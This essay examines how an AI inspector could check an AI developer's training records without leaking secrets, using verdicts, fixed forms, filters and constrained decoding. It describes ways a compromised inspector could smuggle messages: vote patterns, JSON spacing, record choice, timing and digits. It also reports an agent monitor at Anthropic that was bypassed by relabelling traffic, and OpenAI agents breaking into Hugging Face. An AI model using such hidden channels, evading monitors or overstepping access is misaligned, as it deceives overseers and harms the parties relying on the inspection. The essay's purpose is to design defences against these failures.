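An appeal can't undo a signal that has already been sent, but it can expose a false alarm. A developer that counts the alarms overturned on appeal will soon object, so the inspecting party could send only a few signals this way before it was caught. It would do better to avoid alarms and have its model choose between "true" and "unsure", since a developer has less reason to appeal against "unsure". The parties would therefore need to count the "unsure" answers as well.

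A stronger defence is to use several models. Five companies in five countries could each supply one, and a simple gate would release only the majority's answer. Three of the five models would then have to collude to send a false alarm when the evidence clearly shows compliance. In Cankaya's design, three sets of computers must all agree, so any one of them can send a signal by blocking the result. A single dissenter could not do this under a majority vote, but the gate must not reveal the count, because a model could then send a signal by turning a five-to-zero vote into four-to-one.

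The vote protects clear cases better than doubtful ones. If the four honest models split two against two, the compromised model's vote decides the result. If each honest model independently gave an odd answer 17% of the time, this would happen on about 12% of questions. The parties can reduce the risk by asking precise questions, on which honest models rarely split.

Voting would also make the verdicts more reliable. With the same 17% error rate and five honest models, the majority would be wrong only about 4% of the time if the models' errors were independent. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

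### What came out in real trials

Several organisations have tried inspections in which outsiders got results from material they couldn't see. All of these trials used a fixed program that both sides had agreed to run, rather than an AI inspector.

The test that came closest to a verdict without an explanation took place in 2023, when outside researchers studied the recommendation system of Dailymotion, a French video platform. Beers and Toner describe how the company used a secure server running OpenMined's software to hold data about its videos, including how strongly the system recommended each one. The researchers wrote their program using invented data, and Dailymotion reviewed it before letting it run on the real data. They learned that the system did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos, without seeing the real data themselves. According to Beers and Toner, this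 arrangement spared both sides an extensive legal review, which supports the claim that limits on output make access easier to get.

In 2024 OpenMined ran a trial with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic, this time inside a hardware enclave, the commercial form of a sealed environment. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The approved program put the questions to the model, and only the researcher who had started the run received the results, which were the model's output rather than a verdict on it. Agreeing on the program and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including 71 seconds of computing time.

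The first trials with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August. Evaluators wanted to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of the company's commercial models, without showing Google their questions, because a test is worthless if its questions leak into later training. Google wanted to keep the model's weights secret. AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, brought unused questions from the industry group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own on content that is harmful in Singapore.

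*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives two descriptions of what left the enclave. In its outline of the method, the evaluator receives "aggregate metrics", which would be summary scores. But in its account of the trial with AVERI, AVERI decrypted the questions and the model's answers, and its own staff graded the answers, so it must have received their full text. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers.

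Google risked little by releasing whole answers, because any paying customer can get answers from the model. But almost anything an AI inspector writes about the training code it reads could reveal something that no customer sees. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a developer would accept written reports from an inspector, or whether an evaluator would settle for a one-word verdict.

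It does show that a commercial language model can run inside an enclave, which Rowstron's design needs if the AI inspector is to stop sending files elsewhere. It also required considerable trust. Google could not rebuild the model's software entirely from open libraries within the project, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all the code. Google's own services signed and checked the proof of what was running in the enclave. An institute working with a company may accept such terms, but a rival state would not.

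Trask and colleagues found that computing power was no longer the main obstacle, and that most of the effort went into legal agreements and reviewing code. Verdicts might reduce that work for the developer being inspected. When an approved program can release whatever it produces, the developer's reviewers have to understand the whole program to know what might come out. If a filter passes only one of four words, at fixed times, they can work out the largest possible leak from the filter alone, which may be only a few lines long. The inspecting party would still have to examine everything else, because the filter can't correct a wrong verdict.

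## The case for written explanations

Suppose the inspecting state asks whether every training run in a developer's logs followed the rule on readable reasoning, and the AI inspector answers only "false". The state can't tell from this answer how to respond. The developer may have trained a model to reason in raw numbers, which would call for a protest. The inspector may have mistaken a compressed log file for a model's reasoning, which would call for a repeat inspection. Or the inspector may have decided that nobody can read the abbreviations the developer taught a model to use without the list that explains them, which would call for a meeting about what "readable" means.

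The inspecting state can ask narrower questions, but verdicts are least reliable when a rule is unclear, as the changing answers in Rowstron's test showed. A one-sentence explanation would settle which of these things had happened, if the state could believe it.

### What reasons add to a verdict

The sample report on 47 training runs says that the developer's software correctly decoded the abbreviations in all 200 passages that the AI inspector checked. An expert can work out how strong this evidence is. If the software garbled 1.5% of all passages, a random sample of 200 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. But if the model wrote a million passages, even a 1% rate would leave 10,000 unreadable, and the expert might ask for a larger sample.

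Written findings can also report problems that nobody thought to ask about. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws found. The monitor covered only traffic labeled as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting gave an agent's traffic a different label, and the monitor then ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

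Two states would probably not have put that question on a list before the first inspection. An AI inspector checking the ban on unreadable reasoning could make a similar discovery, for instance that the developer's logging tool skips any training run started with a particular option. The inspector could still correctly answer "true" to a question about the logged runs, but that answer would badly mislead the inspecting state. Once someone has found such a gap, a yes/no question can cover it in every later inspection, so free text is most useful in the first inspections and after the developer changes its systems.

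A state that accuses a rival of cheating usually wants its allies to act as well, and a regulator that fines a developer may have to defend the fine in court. A one-word verdict from an AI will do little to persuade allies or a court if the accused replies that the AI made a mistake. The accused developer also needs to know the reasons for the verdict in order to appeal. Rowstron's design already gives the developer these reasons, which reveal no secrets because they describe its own files. They do teach the developer what the inspector notices and overlooks. Sharing reasons safely with allies, judges and voters is harder, because a rival's engineers can read whatever the public reads.

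### Two proposals for reasoned reports

The most detailed plans for written findings concern human inspectors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors examine the leading AI developers much as accountants examine public companies. An audit report would give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind each, and recommendations. The section on scope would list whatever the auditors left out, including anything the developer refused to show them. Brundage and colleagues want the report to be detailed enough for another auditor with the same access to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions.

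The developer's board and senior executives would receive the full report, and so would regulators in some cases. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. Before the auditor finished the report, the developer could correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections would go on record.

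To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work in secure environments or on the developer's premises, under confidentiality agreements backed by contractual and professional penalties. Different auditors could examine different parts of the business, so that nobody sees everything. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly, as an AI inspector would.

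Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which might cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors largely take the company's word. At the highest, they could detect deception by a cheat with ample resources. Brundage and colleagues connect this level, which they consider infeasible today, with checking an agreement between the United States and China. Their example of a conclusion at this level is a single sentence stating that hardware records and cryptographic logs confirm compliance with agreed limits on retraining models for dangerous capabilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion. It gives a verdict and the type of evidence behind it, but reveals nothing about how the developer trains its models. The reasoning would go into the full report, which no state would willingly hand to a rival.

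Charnock, Williams and colleagues want the public to learn much more. Their evaluators would work inside a developer continuously, with the same access as employees who assess similar risks, and would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Each report would give the findings, supporting evidence, main uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer had not yet acted on. The developer could remove narrow kinds of sensitive information but could not change the conclusions. The evaluators would raise serious problems first with a senior employee responsible for safety and then, if the problems remained unresolved, with the board or another oversight body. Later versions of the scheme would add a government body as a last resort.

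Charnock, Williams and colleagues also considered disclosing less. They argue that stating only that an assessment took place could falsely reassure readers, who might take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices were adequate. A summary would be better, but outsiders still couldn't judge the evidence.

Evaluators would work on the company's own devices, under supervision and away from unrelated projects, with limits on what they could take off the premises. They might also have to wait before joining a competitor, as some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival.

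The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to hosting evaluators of this kind. An early trial at OpenAI showed a benefit of having to write a report. In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They planned to spend two days on site but spent six, partly because early drafts of their report had limitations they needed to address.

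All these protections depend on the inspectors fearing a lawsuit or the loss of their careers, and officials of a rival state may fear neither.

The argument for deep access is separate from the argument for written findings. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms, and to make governments and the public more confident in the results. Someone who favours bare verdicts can agree, since the promise of a bare verdict is what persuades the developer to open its files. The disagreement is about whether readers also need the reasons behind a result, which depends on what they do with them.

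### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

An explanation should help its reader notice when the verdict is wrong. Researchers have repeatedly tested this by giving people an AI system's answer, with or without an explanation, and counting how often they accept the answer.

The early results were discouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied tasks at which people and the AI system were about equally good, so each could correct the other. Explanations increased "blind trust rather than appropriate reliance", meaning that people followed the system more often whether it was right or wrong. Explanations written by human experts did no better. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, drew the same lesson from earlier studies, but their title suggests that explanations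 can still help. People may skip checking because it takes more effort than it seems worth, in which case an explanation that makes checking easy should reduce overreliance. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld set a stricter condition in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), arguing that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets the reader verify the answer, and that most explanations don't.

Language models write much more fluent explanations than those older systems did, but fluency alone does not seem to help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a language model's answers. People were more likely to accept an answer that came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong.

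In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the model GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles changed how often people were right. Neutral explanations made people follow the model more often than the prediction alone did, and much of the extra agreement seemed to come on cases where the model was wrong. That last finding is tentative because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

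The participants in these two experiments could draw on some knowledge of their own. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, came closer to an inspecting party's position by choosing people who mostly couldn't check the answer. They gave high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. The participants were split into five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

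| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' results support explanations more strongly than their conclusions do. They conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided version helps people tell right from wrong. But the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

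Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point advantage of the two-sided version on these could easily be chance. But an inspecting party should worry that people in every group accepted roughly half of the wrong answers.

Explanations did much better in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that 40% of those answers were wrong. People who saw only the model's answers corrected 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw its explanations corrected 47.5%. Overall accuracy was 72.5% with explanations and 48.5% without them, compared with 60% for the model alone. Explanations by human experts helped less.

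The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles. In an experiment with 100 people, explanations did not improve accuracy more than the model's answer alone did. In another, 27 people saw the model's answer first and then its explanation. Seeing the answer made them more accurate, but the explanation then increased only their confidence.

The logic questions probably suited explanations because each question contains all the facts the reader needs, in words the explanation can quote. A reader who doubts a step can check it against the text. A reader can also look back at a visual puzzle, but matching a sentence to a pattern of shapes is harder. An inspecting state can't check a report on another country's training logs this way, because it sees only the report.

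### Evidence and argument

Some experiments separate the evidence in an explanation from the argument built on it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check sentences written by an AI model. A second AI system searched the web, quoted what it found, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers tried ten versions of this help, each showing people a different selection of the material.

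The closest analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checking system had low confidence. The system was right about 60.5% of them, while the majority vote of people working without it was right about 71.3%. Showing people only the search results and quotations helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When people also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they followed it too often. But as people gained practice at the task, the quotations stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

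Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the model supplied links to its sources. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. By contrast, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's suggested answers on 122 items where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong.

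People don't always look at evidence when they have it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people whether they would rely on a language model's fact-checks, and let them click to open the two documents behind each one. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with only 55% to 57% of those who got one. The explanations replaced some of the reading but did no clear harm, since all the groups relied on wrong advice about equally often, in roughly a third of cases.

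Some participants used the explanations and the documents together. One reported that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Comparing an explanation with its source is a good way to catch mistakes, but readers can only do this if they have access to both.

Less encouragingly, some participants treated statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable when they couldn't see the names of the sources. Readers might trust a written inspection report for the same reason. The sample report sounds careful partly because it mentions 47 runs, 4,000 abbreviations and 200 passages, but a reader who can't open the files can't tell whether the inspector counted correctly.

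### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An AI inspector can also give a sound explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict. Suppose a developer plants a comment in its code claiming that outside experts have already approved a training run. The comment sways the inspector to answer "true", but the inspector's explanation covers only the 200 passages it checked, so the reader wouldn't learn that the comment had changed its answer.

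*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested language models for this kind of omission by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A planted comment in a developer's code is much like one of these hints, except that the person who plants it wants the inspector to be wrong.

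Those models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about a model that might serve as an inspector now, which could be more or less open about what influenced it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to examine versions of a model saved during training, to see whether its chain of thought is still legible and still reflects the reasoning behind its behaviour. The parties would need to run the same check on the AI inspector, because an inspector whose own reasoning was misleading would be of little use in enforcing a ban on unreadable reasoning.

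Readers can't be relied on to notice whether an explanation describes how a model reached its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have described how R1 worked. Even so, people judged 83% of them helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of R1's own chains of thought.

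This matters less when the reader can examine what an explanation points to. If a report cites the line in a log where a model began writing strings of numbers, the reader can check whether the numbers are there, regardless of what led the inspector to that line.

### When the evidence is the secret

In an inspection, the evidence is often what the developer wants to protect. The inspecting state could check the claim about abbreviations only if the AI inspector released some of the 200 passages, along with the list that decodes them. A rival's engineers could copy the list, and the passages might describe the research the model was working on.

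The inspector could describe the passages without releasing them, but the inspecting state would then have a fluent account that it couldn't check. The experiments give little reason to think that such an account would expose a wrong verdict. It would still reveal the developer's technique, and the inspecting state would gain little from it.

A regulator can avoid this problem if its staff may read the passages on the developer's premises. They can use the written explanation to find the relevant passages, which never leave the building. Both proposals for human inspectors rely on arrangements like this, which is how they can combine detailed reasoning with a commitment to protect secrets.

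The conflict is also milder when the verdict is "false", because a single record can be enough to prove a breach. Releasing only an unreadable string of numbers from a training log might convince most experts while revealing little about how to train a good model. Cankaya's design uses this by pointing the inspecting party to suspicious records only if there is a breach.

To confirm for itself that none of the 47 runs broke the rule, the inspecting state would have to see the records of all 47. A developer that has kept the rule may therefore have to reveal more to prove it than a cheat reveals when caught. It could also lose secrets through a false alarm, if the inspector released the record of a permitted run as proof of a breach.

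A reader who can't open the files can still look for contradictions in what the inspector writes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself than if it had no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction.

A muddled explanation can also be a warning. Participants in the study by Palod and colleagues judged answers more accurately when they found the chain of thought unhelpful. They accepted only 35.6% of those answers, and their judgements were right 66.7% of the time. When they found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right only 55.8% of the time.

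Later events can also contradict a written report. Suppose the developer releases the model in the autumn and its chain of thought is full of symbols that the list of abbreviations doesn't cover, or an engineer leaves the company and mentions 60 training runs in a period for which the inspector counted 47. The inspecting state would know that something was wrong with the report and roughly where to look. A verdict of "true" can also turn out to be mistaken, but it contains much less for later events to contradict. Successive reports also have to agree with each other, so an inspector that invents details in May has to stay consistent with them in June.

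This works better against honest mistakes than against a compromised inspector, which could keep a consistent set of false records. The contradiction may also appear too late to help a state that has held back its own developers for a year because of a false report.

A state might get more out of written reasons than the people in these experiments did. The participants were mostly members of the public who earned a few dollars and spent a few minutes on each question. A state could give experts weeks, and have its own AI systems check every sentence against everything else it knew about the developer. It would also start from distrust, whereas the participants often trusted the AI too readily. But Warren and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI system less used the documents more and its explanations less. A suspicious rival state would probably do the same and ask to see the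 files.

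## Fixed forms and constrained decoding as a middle course

The inspecting state can't tell from a bare "false" whether it faces a real breach, a misread file or a dispute about what "readable" means. A written report could make this clear, but it could also carry thousands of bits of information. As a compromise, the inspector can choose its reasons from a list that both sides agreed on before the inspection, much as a doctor picks a diagnosis code for an insurer.

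Suppose an agreement has eight rules, the first of which requires readable reasoning, and the AI inspector has examined 1,024 of the developer's records. The inspector then fills in one form about the most serious problem it found. In the verdict, it answers whether the developer kept the rules.

| Field | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | One of 8 | 3 |
| Verdict | True, false, unsure, error | 2 |
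| Severity | Borderline, clear, serious | 1.6 |
| Kind of evidence | Training code, training log, model output, internal message | 2 |
| Record | One of 1,024 | 10 |
| Whole form | 393,216 possible forms | 18.6 |

The form can be filled in 393,216 ways (8 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 1,024), so it carries at most about 18.6 bits. That is about nine times as much as a verdict alone, but less than a hundredth of what a 500-word report in ordinary English carries. A compromised inspector would need 14 forms to pass on a 256-bit cryptographic key.

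With this form, a "false" marked "borderline" suggests a dispute about abbreviations, while one marked "serious" suggests raw numbers. A misread file could also lead to a "serious" mark, but the developer could look up the record and explain the mistake.

The form can leak much less about a developer that keeps the rules. The output filter can set every other field to zero unless the verdict is "false". That leaves only three possible forms that don't report a breach, and a choice among them carries 1.6 bits. A compromised inspector can send more only by reporting a breach, which the developer will contest.

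The drawback is that a "true" then comes without reasons. An inspecting party that wants reasons would need further fields, such as a range for the number of training runs examined. A choice among four ranges would add two bits to every inspection.

### Pointing to a record without describing it

The record number takes up more than half of the form's capacity. The inspecting party can use this number because it already holds a fingerprint (hash) of every record. In Cankaya's design, devices on the data centre's network cables compute fingerprints of the passing traffic and send them to the inspecting party, while the developer stores the traffic. The inspecting party later picks fingerprints at random, and the developer must feed the matching records into the sealed environment. The developer fails the check if it can't produce a record or produces one that doesn't match its fingerprint.

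If the form names record 613, the inspecting party looks up fingerprint 613 on its own list. It can't work out the record's contents from the fingerprint, but the developer can no longer swap the record for a harmless one. If the two sides later agree to open the record, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that it is the right one.

Ten bits can still be useful to a rival. The inspecting party notes when each fingerprint arrives, so the record number shows roughly when the suspicious activity took place. Cankaya also allows the developer to publish labels, such as one saying that a run of fingerprints belongs to a file download. Labels help the inspecting party decide what to check, but with them a record number also reveals what kind of activity looked suspicious.

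The fingerprints can also leak information if the records are short and predictable. A rival who suspects a record contains one of 1,000 standard settings can compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. The usual defence is to add a long secret random number to each record before computing its fingerprint. The form's 18.6 bits don't include this leak, because it can happen before any inspection.

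A compromised inspector could also send a message through its choice of which record to cite. If 16 records show the same breach, the choice can carry four bits. The parties can prevent this by requiring the inspector to cite the lowest-numbered record that shows the breach, and the developer can check that it did. This rule would also help in Cankaya's design, where three sets of computers must produce identical outputs, because three honest inspectors might otherwise cite three different records.

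### How constrained decoding fills in the form

A language model that is supposed to fill in a form may add a polite introduction or invent a fifth verdict. Constrained decoding prevents this. Normally, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software draws one token according to these probabilities, and the process starts again with the longer text. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, set out how engineers add a constraint to this loop. In the case of the inspection form, it works like this:

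1. Engineers write the form down as a grammar, a set of rules for which texts are allowed. One rule might be that a verdict is "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
2. Software turns the grammar into an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of several states, such as "waiting for the verdict". Each new piece of text moves it to another state.
3. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a complete form. It gives these a 1 and all the others a 0. This list of ones and zeros is the mask.
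4. The software sets the probability of every blocked token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 100% again. This is called renormalisation.
5. The software draws one of the remaining tokens, updates the automaton and returns to the third step, until the form is complete.

If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *m*(*t*) is its entry in the mask, the new probability is

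*p*(*t*) × *m*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*s*) × *m*(*s*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *s* in the vocabulary.

The third step is hard to program because a model's tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains that one token may span several units or only part of one. For example, the model might write "unsure" as "uns" and "ure". Checking a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens at every step would also be slow. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes how XGrammar, a widely used engine, saves time by storing in advance which tokens it can always accept or reject. XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton, which also tracks which brackets are still open, though a flat inspection form doesn't need this feature.

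Suppose the model is about to give its verdict and assigns a probability of 50% to "The", 25% to "false", 20% to "true" and 5% to "unsure". "The" would begin a sentence, so the mask blocks it. The other three add up to 50%, and dividing each by 0.5 gives 50% for "false", 40% for "true" and 10% for "unsure". "False" is still 1.25 times as likely as "true".

Masking can distort the result when an allowed answer begins with the same word as a forbidden one. Suppose a badly designed form allows only "compliant", "breach" and "no logs", where each word is one token. If the model's most probable answer is "no breach", which isn't on the list, it may write "no" and then have to finish with "logs".

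| Answer | Model without a mask | With the mask | Model's own proportions among allowed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach | 60% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Compliant | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Breach | 15% | 15% | 37.5% |
| No logs | 5% | 65% | 12.5% |

The mask lets the model write "no" because "no logs" is allowed, but "logs" is then the only word that can follow. As a result, the form will report missing logs 65% of the time, even though the model gave "no logs" a probability of only 5%.

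Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *The Parser Already Knows*, in which masking produces one string half the time when it should appear one time in 17. They trained a small program to predict which tokens are likely to lead to a valid text and adjust the probabilities accordingly. By a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the output was four to five times closer to the right proportions than with masking alone, and the method took at most 25% longer.

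A simpler way to avoid the problem is to give each option on the inspection form a single-token code, such as A, B or C. The model then fills in each field in one step, and the mask preserves the options' relative probabilities. The prompt should also list the codes, so that the model doesn't start writing something else.

### A separate filter

The inspected party needs a limit that holds even if somebody has tampered with the AI inspector. Constrained decoding can't provide one, because the mask runs in the same complex software as the model, and whoever controls that software can switch it off.

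The mask can also fail without tampering. Geng and colleagues tested four open-source engines on JSON Schema, a standard language for describing forms, using an official test suite with 45 categories. XGrammar let through at least one forbidden output in 38 categories, Outlines in eight, llama.cpp in seven and Guidance in one. These figures date from early 2025, and a simple form would use few of the features tested. But engineers are still finding faults in such software. In March 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-25048* (2026) reported that deeply nested input could crash XGrammar, a fault its developers have since fixed. In July, GitLab's *CVE-2026-55574* (2026) reported that a user could freeze vLLM, which runs language models, by submitting a short text pattern as the required format. Neither report describes a data leak, but in an inspection a crash or long delay could itself serve as a signal.

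The inspected party should therefore rely on the output filter outside the model. Shumailov and colleagues suggest defining the permitted outputs as a regular language, a simple kind of grammar that a small automaton can check. A separate enclave would filter and transform whatever the model produced. The transformation matters because a filter that only checks the form will pass on the model's own text, including any odd spacing. A better filter looks up each field in the agreed list, discards the model's text and writes a new message in one standard form.

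That message can be a single number. If the options in each field are numbered from zero, the filter calculates

49,152 × rule + 12,288 × verdict + 4,096 × severity + 1,024 × evidence + record

Suppose the inspector reports that the developer broke the first rule (rule 0, verdict 1), that the breach is serious (2), and that the evidence is in a training log (1), in record 613. The sum is 12,288 + 8,192 + 1,024 + 613 = 22,117, and the filter sends "022117". Each form has exactly one six-digit number, so a compromised inspector can't hide a message by writing the same finding in a different way. If the filter can't read the model's form, it sends 036864, the number for "error".

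Each side can read a program this short line by line and build its own copy to compare. This is often impossible with larger software. *Double Blind Evals* notes that outsiders can't exactly reproduce individual builds of the operating system in Google's enclave, because the build process uses private signing keys.

Others have proposed similar controls for evaluators who need more than a verdict. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "governed egress pipeline" to limit what evaluators can extract when they study a model's internal computations. According to the proposal, the secure hardware is ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the layer that supplies evaluators with signals.

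In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) let the model answer in free text, while a monitor checks each answer and paraphrases any that contain sensitive information. They found negligible leakage in tests that included deliberate attacks. But a paraphrase can still be almost any text, so the inspected party gets no useful cap on how much information could leak. A fixed form provides a cap that holds even against untested attacks.

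### What a careless form lets through

A form can look strict and still leave room for a message much longer than the finding. The figures below assume that the inspector's text is not rewritten before it leaves the sealed environment.

| Opening | What it could carry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A comment box of 100 characters | About 650 bits | Replace it with agreed codes |
| A confidence score with 15 decimal places | 50 bits | Use three bands: low, medium, high (1.6 bits) |
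| Optional spaces between the parts of the form | 20 bits | Rewrite with fixed spacing |
| Five fields in any order | 7 bits | Fix the order |
| A length anywhere from 1 to 1,024 characters | 10 bits | Pad to a fixed length |
| Release at any second within 20 minutes | 10 bits | Release at a fixed time |

The spaces in a form can carry more information than its five fields together. In JSON, the usual format for such forms, five fields with their names and punctuation make 21 pieces with 20 gaps between them, and the inspector can put a space in each gap or leave it out. Most software ignores these spaces, so an official who reads the form on a screen may never see them.

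Commercial services that make a model fill in a form close only some of these openings. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees that the model's answer has the required fields and that each field is of the right type, such as a number or text. But Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* notes that the service can't enforce limits on the size of a number or the length of a text. A confidence score with any number of digits could therefore pass the format check, so the separate filter has to impose the limit.

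Padding means adding characters until every message has the same length. It also protects against outsiders, because encryption usually hides a message's contents but not its length. Without it, a third country watching the line could tell "true" from "unsure" by the extra letters. The padding should be predictable, such as all zeros, because a compromised inspector could hide a message in random-looking padding. The six-digit number already has a fixed length, and a clock outside the model can release it at a fixed time.

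The inspecting party loses some information when it receives bands instead of exact figures. If a model wrote a million passages of reasoning, "over 95% readable" could mean that almost 50,000 were unreadable. The parties can reduce this loss by choosing narrow bands where their decision would change. If they would tolerate one unreadable passage in 1,000 but not one in 100, they need a boundary between 99% and 99.9% and can use wide bands elsewhere.

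### What format limits do to accuracy

A form is of little use if filling it in makes the AI inspector less accurate. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that language models reasoned worse when they had to answer in a set format. Will Kurt, of the software company dottxt, replied that the tests had used poor prompts and badly designed forms. When Geng and colleagues ran three tasks from this debate on a small Llama model, constraining its output to a set format did no harm and often helped slightly. On school mathematics problems, the model got 80.1% right without the constraint and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on which software enforced the format.

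Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it with a mask separately. Six open models averaged 61.5% when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the drop therefore came from the request. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format.

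The mask did serious harm in one case. GPT-5.4 nano performed well with a mask for JSON, but with a mask for XML, another common format, its accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on forms had mostly used JSON. An inspection form in an unusual notation could cause the same problem, so the parties should test the exact form with the exact model they plan to use.

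Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proved in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that masking can't make the right answer less likely if the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same and the form allows that answer. At each step, the mask divides the probability of the next correct token by a number no greater than one, so the probability stays the same or rises. In tests on open models, ruling out impossible answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. If a task called for four letters, for example, the mask blocked everything else.

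But the proof counts a correct answer as wrong if it doesn't use the prescribed wording. Suppose the developer in the "no logs" example has kept the rules. The probability of "compliant" is still 20% under the mask, as the proof requires. Without the mask, a human reader would also have understood "no breach" and so received the right message 80% of the time.

The usual remedy is to let the model reason freely before it fills in the form. Lee and colleagues had open models answer in ordinary text and then convert the answer in a second step. Compared with writing directly in the format, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Letting the models think before they answered in a single step improved accuracy in 43 comparisons but reduced it in 11. An inspected party has no reason to object to either method, because the draft stays inside the sealed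 environment and the form still carries at most 18.6 bits. The two-step method uses about twice as many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues describe a method that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons freely until it produces an agreed token that switches the mask on.

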